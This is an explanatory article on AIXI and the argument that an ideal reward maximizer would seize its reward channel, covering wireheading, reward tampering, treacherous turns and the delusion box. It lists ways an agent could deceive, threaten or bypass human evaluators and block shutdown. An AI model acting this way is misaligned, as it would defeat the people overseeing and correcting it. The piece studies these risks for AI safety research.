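# AIXI and the Argument That a Reward-Maximizing Agent Would Seize Control of Its Reward

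## What AIXI is and what reward seizure means

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which covers data from an unknown source, with sequential decision theory, which finds the best actions for an agent that already knows the probabilities of their outcomes. AIXI is a reinforcement learner, meaning that it learns from numerical rewards and needs no explicit instructions. It starts with no knowledge of any task or of its environment. If someone rewards it for playing chess well, it should learn chess, and the same definition should also work for driving a car.

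The definition leaves only a few technical choices open, so one can ask fairly exact questions about how the agent would behave, such as what AIXI would do if its actions could affect the process that produces its rewards. Several researchers have concluded that it would take control of that process, and then of whatever might interfere with it. Hutter now takes this worry seriously too. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give.

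### Actions, percepts and histories

In each cycle, the AIXI agent emits an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. Hutter (2003) separates reward from observation in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* because people will eventually be part of the agent's environment, and the reward channel lets them dictate what counts as good. Rewards can be rare. A chess player might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over its lifetime.

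The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action. An environment takes a history and the latest action and returns the next percept, or a probability for each possible percept. Most of the theory of reinforcement learning adds further assumptions about the environment, for instance that its rules stay the same over time, or that the current state holds all the information the agent needs. AIXI's environments only have to be computable.

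Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this arrangement to a very clever person playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The player may not know which game is running, and copes by considering every game it could be. For AIXI, the possible games are all computer programs that read actions and write percepts.

The output of those programs includes rewards, so AIXI has to infer the rule that generates its rewards, along with everything else, from the history. Different programs can explain the same past rewards in quite different ways.

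### Program length and the Solomonoff prior

For any finite history, infinitely many programs reproduce it exactly but disagree about what comes next, so AIXI weights them by length, giving shorter programs more weight.

The underlying measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which is defined relative to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine print x. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string from a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. No general method can compute K, so K can only be approximated from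 above, by finding shorter and shorter programs that print x.

Solomonoff turned this into a probability. The prior probability of x is the chance that the universal machine's output begins with x when its input is random bits from a fair coin. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so the prior is the sum of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> over all the programs whose output begins with x. Each additional bit halves a program's contribution, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Hutter traces the idea to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

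Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Such probabilities form a semimeasure, and the missing amount is called the semimeasure loss. Some researchers interpret this loss as the agent's chance of dying, though Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation.

### Updating and the universal mixture

As percepts arrive, the weights change by Bayes' rule. If w(ν) is the prior weight of a hypothesis ν, and ν gave probability P<sub>ν</sub>(h) to the percepts in the history h, given the actions taken, then the new weight is

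$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

A hypothesis gains weight when it gave what happened a higher probability than its competitors did. If a deterministic hypothesis predicted something else, its weight drops to zero. The universal mixture, usually written ξ, is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted this way. AIXI uses ξ where ordinary decision theory would use the true probabilities.

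This substitute is well justified for pure prediction. Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any computable process, the total expected squared error of the mixture's predictions, summed over an infinite future, is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of that process in bits, plus a constant. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 350, plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the expected error shrinks toward zero. Hutter extended this convergence result to agents that act, but it covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes and doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about actions it never tries.

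### The action rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle that counts, so m sets the horizon.
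- a, o and r are an action, an observation and a reward, and the subscript gives the cycle.
- U is the universal Turing machine, q is a program that describes a possible environment, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.
- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, when fed the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>, print exactly the percepts o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>.
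- The bracket is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ over o and r adds up the possible percepts of one cycle, each max selects the best action in one cycle, and "arg max" returns the action itself instead of its value.

The rule is easiest to read from the right. The last sum gives the weight of a possible future, which is the combined weight of all programs that would produce it. Every such future begins with the history so far, so programs that contradict that history drop out, and no separate step is needed for Bayesian updating. Noisy environments are also covered, because Hutter represents them as mixtures of deterministic ones. The rule then multiplies each weight by the total reward in that future and works backwards to the present.

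The maxima and sums alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. AIXI chooses its action in cycle k+1 after receiving the percept of cycle k, so its plan must include a best action for each possible percept.

For example, suppose the agent has one choice left to make and only two hypotheses remain, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2.

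| Hypothesis | Length | Weight now | Action A pays | Action B pays | Weight after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Second | 5 bits | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

Action A is worth 0.6 under either hypothesis. Action B is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, so AIXI takes A. If AIXI first receives an observation that is ten times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, the weights go from 0.8 : 0.2 to 0.8 : 2, which normalizes to about 0.29 and 0.71. B is now worth about 0.83, so AIXI takes B. Any observation more than twice as likely under the second hypothesis would have changed the choice, so fairly weak evidence can overcome a two-bit simplicity advantage.

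The alternation also makes AIXI value information, as the same numbers show. Suppose AIXI could see a signal revealing which hypothesis is true before choosing. With probability 0.8 it would take A and receive 0.6, and with probability 0.2 it would take B and receive 1, for an expected reward of 0.68. Without the signal it expects 0.6, so it would give up as much as 0.08 of reward to see it. AIXI's definition includes no bonus for novelty, so it explores only as far as it expects the information to increase its total reward.

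### In what sense AIXI is optimal

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. For example, a program written for chess will beat a newly started AIXI at chess. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He proved that a variant of AIXI collects as much reward in the long run as an agent that knew the true environment from the start, provided that some learner can do so in the given class of environments.

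A stronger result, a bound on how much reward AIXI loses while it learns, is not possible. Hutter notes that no agent that acts can have a guarantee like the one for passive prediction. A wrong action, unlike a wrong forecast, can permanently cut the agent off from part of the world.

A more awkward limitation is that the average AIXI maximizes depends on the universal machine that defines program length, and the effect of this choice does not fade with experience for an acting agent as it does in prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, for any small number ε, there is another universal mixture under which AIXI scores at most ε while the best attainable score is at least 1 − ε. The construction places almost all the weight on one environment chosen to make AIXI fail and spreads the rest over all the others, so no hypothesis has weight zero and the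 mixture still counts as universal. The same method can make a policy of doing nothing score within ε of the best attainable score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the theory and also warns that, with a bad enough prior, AIXI never converges to acting optimally.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that it picks what is best according to its mixture. Whether that is also best in the actual world depends on the prior and on what the agent has observed so far. So even if seizing its reward would be optimal in the actual world, it does not follow that AIXI would seize it.

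### Why nobody can run it

AIXI is a mathematical definition that no algorithm can carry out exactly. Applying its rule requires knowing which of infinitely many programs reproduce a given history, and no procedure can determine this in general because some programs run forever without printing another symbol. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses at AIXI's action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) add in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI may be even harder to compute than this, unless one accepts actions that are only very nearly the best. Computable approximations exist, and one has learned to play Pacman.

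AIXI is still used as a reference point even though it is uncomputable. In a Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues place it at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence that runs from human-level systems through superintelligence. They measure intelligence by the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the top score by definition. Shane Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the report, so its use of their score is not an independent endorsement. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They caution that AIXI is a learning procedure, so it should be compared with a training algorithm, while a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same data.

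### Wireheading

Wireheading means obtaining reward by interfering with the process that delivers it, instead of doing the intended task. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the chess player again. If the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a moderately capable agent will try to win, but a sufficiently capable one will find that it can alter its sensors to always report the maximum reward.

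They also formalize the idea simply. A judge looks at the state of the world s and issues an inner reward, say 1 if the agent has won. The agent receives r = d<sub>s</sub>(inner reward), where the function d<sub>s</sub> stands for whatever lies between the judge and the agent's input. Normally d<sub>s</sub> passes the number through unchanged. Wireheading replaces d<sub>s</sub> with another function, in the extreme case one that returns 1 whatever the judge decided. A reinforcement learner ranks actions by the expected value of r alone, so it values a reward of 1 from a rigged sensor as much as a reward of 1 from winning the game. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of agents in this family, concludes that wireheading is rational for a reward maximizer almost by definition.

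*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, though people often conflate the two. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but is a poor measure of what the designers wanted. For example, an agent meant to make deadly diseases less common could succeed by killing everything that can fall ill. If it instead edited the database that holds the disease figures, it would be wireheading. A more careful specification of the reward might rule out the first outcome, but it would not prevent the second, because the edited figures would look just as good under any specification.

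### Reward seizure

Wireheading by itself might be harmless. An agent that sets its reward to the maximum and then does nothing until someone shuts it down has failed at its job but hurt nobody. In reward seizure, the agent goes further and takes lasting control of the reward process and of the resources needed to protect it from interference. Other names for reward seizure include "reward hijacking" and "reward tampering", though some authors also use these terms for wireheading alone.

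*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a reward-maximizing agent to a trained bear. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by handing it fish, but a grown grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and the tricks no longer matter to it. The comparison illustrates well how training can fail when the trainee gets stronger. It covers only the first half of seizure, because a bear that has grabbed one fish has not secured its future supply.

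Hutter's 2012 survey lists things an AIXI-controlled robot might do in human society, including manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward. The list also includes "taking drugs", his name for hacking the reward system. He answered that the robot probably would not do this, since an early death would make its long-term reward small. That reasoning assumes that the addict dies young, so it would not apply to an agent that could hack its reward and also keep itself running. The agent's long horizon, which Hutter counted against hacking, would then be a reason to protect the hack. The delusion box, a thought experiment about agents that can rewrite their own inputs, formally tests whether an agent would hack its reward.

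### The argument in outline

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a compact version of the argument that AIXI would seize control of its reward. The full argument starts from AIXI's action rule, which adds up the reward numbers in its percepts and contains no other term for the task. Those numbers come from a physical process, such as a person pressing keys on a computer, and AIXI's actions can affect that process. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that reward depends on which key is pressed. Because this hypothesis is true, AIXI will probably come to favor it over the others as evidence accumulates. The hypothesis predicts that some course of action would put the keys under AIXI's control and yield the maximum reward in every later cycle, which is more than AIXI would get by doing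 the task. People who might take back the keys or switch off the computer reduce the expected total, so a better plan also removes their means of doing so, and over a long enough horizon the extra reward outweighs the effort. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected total, so if such a plan is available, AIXI finds it and carries it out.

Only the first and last of these steps follow from the definition. The steps in between are claims about how the agent connects to the physical world, what it would come to believe about its rewards, and what its actions could achieve. Cohen and colleagues argue for these claims informally and do not prove them as a theorem. They qualify the two claims that need it, saying that the true hypothesis will "likely" dominate and that the takeover follows "if" a policy for it exists.

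## Reward as an input that crosses the boundary between agent and world

AIXI's action rule adds up rewards that reach AIXI as part of its input. In his 2003 text, Hutter writes each reward as a function of the percept, r(x<sub>i</sub>), where x<sub>i</sub> is everything the agent receives in cycle i. The environment therefore affects the total only through the percepts it outputs. Suppose two environments answer every sequence of actions with the same percepts, but one contains a city of people and the other only a simulation of their outward behavior. Every policy has the same value in both, so nothing in AIXI's definition could make it prefer the first.

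The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes agents that value states of the environment from agents that value observations. An agent that maximizes the number of paperclips in existence is the first kind. AIXI is the second kind, as is a game-playing agent that values the score it sees. The distinction makes no practical difference if each observation can come from only one state of the world, as in many toy problems. It matters when different states can produce the same reward input, which is possible whenever the reward travels through physical equipment.

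AIXI was a natural first place to raise this worry because it is completely specified and has unlimited computing power. The designer of an ordinary learning program accused of cheating can reply that the program is too weak to find the trick, or that the next version will include a safeguard, but neither reply applies to AIXI. Yudkowsky and Muhia compare it in *AIXI* to the perfect rolling sphere of introductory physics, which is unrealistic but has to be understood before the harder cases.

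### From the finished task to the percept

Imagine that AIXI controls a house robot, choosing one action per minute. Its task is to keep the kitchen clean. Once an hour a human evaluator looks at the kitchen through a camera and presses a key if it is clean. The key sends a signal down a wire, the signal sets a register in the robot's computer to 1, and AIXI reads the register as the reward part of its next percept. At all other times the register holds 0.

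| Link | Intended course | Another way to the same percept |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and camera | The camera shows a clean kitchen | The robot feeds the camera an old picture |
| Judgement | The evaluator decides the kitchen is clean | The robot deceives her about what she sees |
| Key press | She presses the key | The robot threatens her, or puts someone else at the key |
| Wire and register | The signal sets the register to 1 | The robot sends its own signal or overwrites the register |
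| Percept | AIXI receives a reward of 1 | AIXI receives a reward of 1 |

Only the last row appears in AIXI's definition. The kitchen, the evaluator and the wire matter to AIXI only to the extent that they help it predict what the last row will contain.

The rows about the evaluator follow *Universal agents and utility functions*, an essay in which a man called Bob rewards AIXI by pushing a button. AIXI could further Bob's goals, but it could also deceive him, threaten him or have another person replace him. If a small box computes the reward instead of a person, the agent might still reprogram the box or find an unintended physical route into it.

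*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides such interference by where it happens. The agent can corrupt the information on which the reward is based, as with the old camera picture. It can also change the mechanism that turns this information into a number, including any feedback that people use to correct the mechanism. In one of the paper's examples, some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly through ordinary game actions.

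Suppose the house robot has 10,000 minutes left, in which honest cleaning yields at most 166 rewards of 1. Suppose also that overwriting the register takes 1,000 minutes to arrange and then yields a reward of 1 every minute, for a total of 9,000, and that a failed attempt yields nothing. AIXI would choose the overwrite if it gave the attempt more than about a 2% chance of success. With only 1,000 minutes left, it would clean, because arranging the overwrite would take all the remaining time.

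The chain does not prove that AIXI will interfere with it. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. They use causal diagrams to look for such goals, but warn that a diagram can only rule them out. If no causal path leads from the agent's actions through a component to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence that component. If there is a path, as there is through every link in the table, whether the agent has such a goal depends on the actual probabilities.

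### The Cartesian boundary

Hutter describes the agent and its environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its action on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes the percept on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* says that only "sensory bits and action bits" pass through the barrier between agent and environment. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic because they seem to be made of different stuff from their worlds. This is almost literally true of AIXI, since its environments are computable and AIXI is not. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) use AIXI as the fully dualistic starting point of a spectrum, along which they place more and more of the agent inside its environment.

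AIXI's beliefs and its rule for choosing actions are on the agent's side of the boundary, where nothing in the world can read or change them. AIXI can't change them either, so it can't raise its total reward by redefining the sum or counting a 0 as a 1. It can raise the total only by changing the rewards it receives, and everything that determines those rewards is in the world, where its actions have effects.

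No physical machine has such a boundary, because its processor and memory are also objects in the world. But the argument about reward does not rely on this, because the key and the wire belong to the environment even in the idealized picture. The agent can therefore tamper with them without access to its own workings.

### The programmers' button

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a button that AIXI's programmers press whenever AIXI does something they like. The arrangement is attractive because the programmers only have to recognize what they want, not write it down, and AIXI can use its intelligence to work out what pleases them. But AIXI can also use that intelligence to take control of the button, which would bring it more reward than pleasing the programmers.

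The programmers might not see this coming. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the system may behave as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". An agent that expects its programmers to stop an early attempt has a reason to wait, so a long record of good behavior while they control the button is weak evidence of what it will do later.

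An obvious repair is to build the button into the agent as a sealed box that watches events and issues rewards. The box could even be intelligent and punish attempts to modify it. Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent that understands its situation would still try to take control of the box. Enclosing the box in the agent makes little difference because AIXI's definition puts the boundary at the point where the number arrives, so a box that produces the number is part of the environment even if it sits inside the robot's chest. Punishment may discourage tampering for a while, but it also comes from the box, so a successful attack would end it. A different repair is to have the agent use the box's contents to evaluate its plans instead of trying to get high numbers out of the box, but this agent would no longer be AIXI.

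In his 2012 survey, Hutter put some hope in upbringing. He wrote that AIXI needs a protected childhood with suitable training, and that its later conduct probably depends on how people raise it. For instance, he suggested that AIXI would probably commit suicide if its teachers had raised it to believe it would go to heaven. Such training changes what AIXI expects its actions to lead to. Teachers could perhaps convince a young AIXI that touching the button always ends badly, but the belief would have to survive whatever AIXI learned later. They still could not make it care about anything except the sum of its rewards.

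### How the argument developed before 2011

Wei Dai (2002), a computer engineer, stated the core of the objection in *Re: decision theory papers*, a mailing-list reply sent on 25 April, the day after Hutter invited the list to discuss his theory. Dai observed that the agent presumably has real objectives beyond maximizing an abstract number. In Hutter's model, these are hidden in the environment's program, which has to judge the agent's decisions and reward it accordingly. Unless the judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect rewards "without actually accomplishing any real objectives" (spelling corrected). Dai gave drug abusers as an example. Assuming a sufficiently clever judge would only move the problem elsewhere.

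Dai also proposed working toward a solution in which the evaluation is part of the agent and the agent's objectives can refer to the internal state of the environment, since people care about things they will never observe, such as what happens after their deaths. He expected this to be very difficult because it requires a theory of the internal states of arbitrary programs. His post discusses an agent exploiting a weak judge, but it does not claim that the agent would seize resources to defend its rewards.

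Hutter's text of January 2003 contains a short passage on the subject, though later researchers usually cite the corresponding page of his 2005 book. In the 2003 passage he already discusses threats to human teachers and makes the comparison with drugs, and he repeats both in his 2012 survey. He regards the manipulation of teachers as a general social problem that any successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI. He raises direct hacking of the reward feedback only for cases with no humans to manipulate.

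Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. As the discussion continued on mailing lists, Dai complained in October 2004 that this design had inherited from AIXI the problem of a carelessly defined goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about advanced AI, replied in *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity* that this summed up the entire problem of "Friendly AI". In a January 2005 post he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

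Steve Omohundro broadened the argument in 2008 by claiming that goal-seeking systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Because his claim covers systems with almost any goal, it gives a reason to expect self-protection but gives little information about reward channels in particular. Daniel Dewey combined the two concerns in a 2011 paper with an appendix titled "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". In a hostile newsgroup review of the paper, Welch (2011) agreed with the appendix that reward maximizers will succumb to wireheading if they become too intelligent, but objected that Dewey's alternative was a reward maximizer under another name. The case against AIXI was informal until Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau published the first formal results, also in 2011.

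### True reward and observed reward

A later formal model separates the number an agent receives from the number it ought to receive. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, written Ṙ(s). A corruption function C<sub>s</sub>, the counterpart of d<sub>s</sub> in Everitt and Hutter's account of wireheading, turns the true reward into the observed reward:

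$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

The main example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that C<sub>shower</sub> returns 1 whatever the true reward. The model also covers a case with no broken hardware, in which a boat-racing program circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The model treats wireheading and ordinary reward hacking as the same mathematical problem because the observed reward differs from the true one in both.

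They measure failure by regret, which is the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knows the world from the start. The worst-case regret of a policy π is its regret in whichever possible world suits it least. Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns a class of worlds M that allows every true reward function and every corruption function. For any policy π, starting state s<sub>0</sub> and number of steps t,

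$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi,s_0,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\check{\pi}}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\check{\pi},s_0,t)$$

So even the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward Ṙ(s) becomes 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. For example, a robot that can either bake cakes or stand in the shower might face the following pair.

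| Activity | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in the first world | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shower reading is corrupt in the first world, while in the mirror world it is correct and the cake reading is corrupt. A robot that always bakes loses nothing in the first world and 0.8 per step in the mirror world, and the reverse is true for a robot that always showers. Splitting the time equally loses 0.4 per step in both worlds, and no other split has a better worst case. More experience doesn't help, because the robot's observations are the same in both worlds.

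Everitt and colleagues say this result is unsurprising. If any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The theorem shows that a designer has to assume something about how rewards can be corrupted, and it holds even for an agent that tries to maximize the true reward.

Their second negative result is more informative because it assumes a much easier problem. Only a limited number of states are corrupt, the agent can never get stuck, it can stay in any state it likes, and states with high true reward are common. They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward, as AIXI does, with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. In some classes of worlds that meet all these conditions, both do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states outside the area known to be safe, each can lose 0.99 reward per step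 in the long run. The first agent goes to the corrupt state because observed reward is highest there. The second settles in the state whose observed reward it considers the best evidence of high true reward, and it cannot discover that this state is corrupt. Changing the agent's goal is therefore not enough if it still learns from the same channel.

Optimizing less hard gives partial protection. Everitt and colleagues analyze an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the easy conditions hold, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. The method relies on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, and it gives up the maximization that defines AIXI.

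### Information that escapes the theorem

Everitt and colleagues argue that with ordinary reward, an agent can learn a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot learns the reward for showering only while it stands in the shower, where the sensor is broken, so nothing contradicts the false reading. They propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is part of its job.

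The smallest example has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but if one observation is corrupt, they could also be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. Now suppose that the agent receives a report on both states from each state, and both reports give 0 and 1. The agent can then be certain that these are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

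Under the general theorem, an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, the majority of reports are correct. The average regret of an agent that maximizes expected true reward then shrinks to zero. The learning time can still be very long. The bound in the proof grows exponentially with the time needed to get from one state to another, and is about 40 trillion steps for 100 states, two actions and a travel time of 10 steps.

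Everitt and colleagues judge several ways of teaching values by this standard. Ordinary reward passes only if nothing is corrupt. Stories about good and bad conduct do well because an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. Careful human evaluations received in a secure laboratory also do well. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward by watching a human who knows it, is less secure because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent misperceives the human's action in one state, gets no evidence about that state from anywhere else, and stays there permanently.

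Better information alone would not change AIXI's behavior. The positive result applies to an agent that maximizes true reward. If AIXI received the same reports as observations, it could learn with great confidence that its designers don't want it to stand in the shower, and it would still stand there as long as doing so produced a higher reward input.

The theorem's conditions also fit sensor faults better than deliberate seizure. If a robot permanently rewires its own reward sensor, every later state is corrupt, so corrupt states may no longer be a small minority. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, including back to a safe one. That assumption fails if the agent takes control of its reward and prevents anyone from reversing the change.

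## The delusion box and four ideal agents that can control their inputs

Everitt and colleagues studied what an agent can learn through a corrupted channel. Six years earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau had asked what an agent would do if it could corrupt the channel itself. They imagined four idealized agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite everything an agent perceives. They concluded that the agents that maximize reward, pursue a goal, or try to predict their inputs would all use the box, and that only the agent that seeks knowledge would not use it constantly.

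### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the world outside the agent into an inner environment, which is what people would ordinarily call the real world, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. In step t the inner environment outputs an observation o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>. The box applies a function d<sub>t</sub> to it, and the agent receives the result:

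$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent chooses this function. Each of its actions has two parts, a<sub>t</sub> = ⟨d<sub>t</sub>, a<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>⟩, where d<sub>t</sub> is a program for the box to run and a<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub> is an ordinary action in the inner environment. A house robot could walk across the kitchen and, in the same step, program the box to output a reward of 1. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau use "observation" for the whole percept, including the reward, so the box can change the reward too.

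The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. The inner environment and the box both lie outside the agent's Cartesian boundary, so it treats them as a single ordinary environment and has to learn from experience that some of its actions alter its own input.

The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out reward. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world would probably find one, because it would have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its sensors.

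### Four things to maximize

All four agents plan as AIXI does, but with any prior ρ over computable environments. The value at time t of a history h, with length |h|, is

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The utility function u(h) gives the agent's score for the history h so far, and the horizon function w(t, k) gives the weight that an agent planning at time t puts on its score in step k. The agents differ only in these two functions.

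| Agent | Score for a history | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 in the step in which the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
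| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior weight of all environments that fit the history | 1 for the step exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

AIXI is the reward-maximizing agent with the Solomonoff prior as ρ. The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and its test for success depends only on its observations. The prediction-seeking agent always guesses the observation that is most probable under ρ. The knowledge-seeking agent's score is −ρ(h), which rises toward zero as the history rules out more environments. Its horizon function gives weight to how much it will know at one distant time, however little it learns before then.

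### The reward-maximizing agent

Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 is that the reward-maximizing agent will use the box. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward per step it expects without the box.

Suppose the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 in every step. If the box exists, it receives 1. If not, it receives at least 0. Its expected reward per step is therefore at least p. Now suppose it ignores the box. If the box exists, it receives r. If not, it receives at most 1. Its expected reward is then at most pr + (1 − p). Using the box is certainly better once

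$$p > pr + (1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

| Average reward without the box (r) | Belief in the box that is certainly enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An agent that already earns high reward needs to be more certain before using the box, because the box can add less to its reward. The threshold approaches 1 as r approaches 1.

The agent may well switch earlier, since the derivation uses the assumptions least favorable to the box. It assumes that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and honest work earns a perfect reward. If honest work instead earns r in every world, the condition for switching weakens to p > r, so an agent that earns 0.5 needs a probability above 0.5. If a failed attempt also loses no reward, because the agent carries on with its task in the other half of its action, any probability above zero is enough.

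In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) points out that the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to AIXI, because the prior ρ can assign probabilities in any way. The Solomonoff prior therefore affects only whether the agent comes to believe in the box strongly enough to use it. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine would also use the box, because its proofs would concern the same reward, which the box increases.

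The term "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centers of their brains. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) reports that rats in later experiments preferred the current to food to the point of starvation. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to these rats for a reward-maximizing agent, because the agent's action directly raises its reward signal. The other three agents have no reward signal, so Hibbard regards the box as a natural extrapolation for them.

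### The goal-seeking agent

Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will also use the box. Suppose that a sequence of five observations would satisfy its goal, and that the quickest honest plan takes 20 steps. The agent could program the box to output those five observations one after another. Because the weight halves with each step, reaching the goal this way is worth 2<sup>−5</sup> if the box exists, or at least p × 2<sup>−5</sup> in expectation. The honest plan is worth at most 2<sup>−20</sup>. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

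$$p > \frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-5}} = 2^{-15} \approx 0.00003$$

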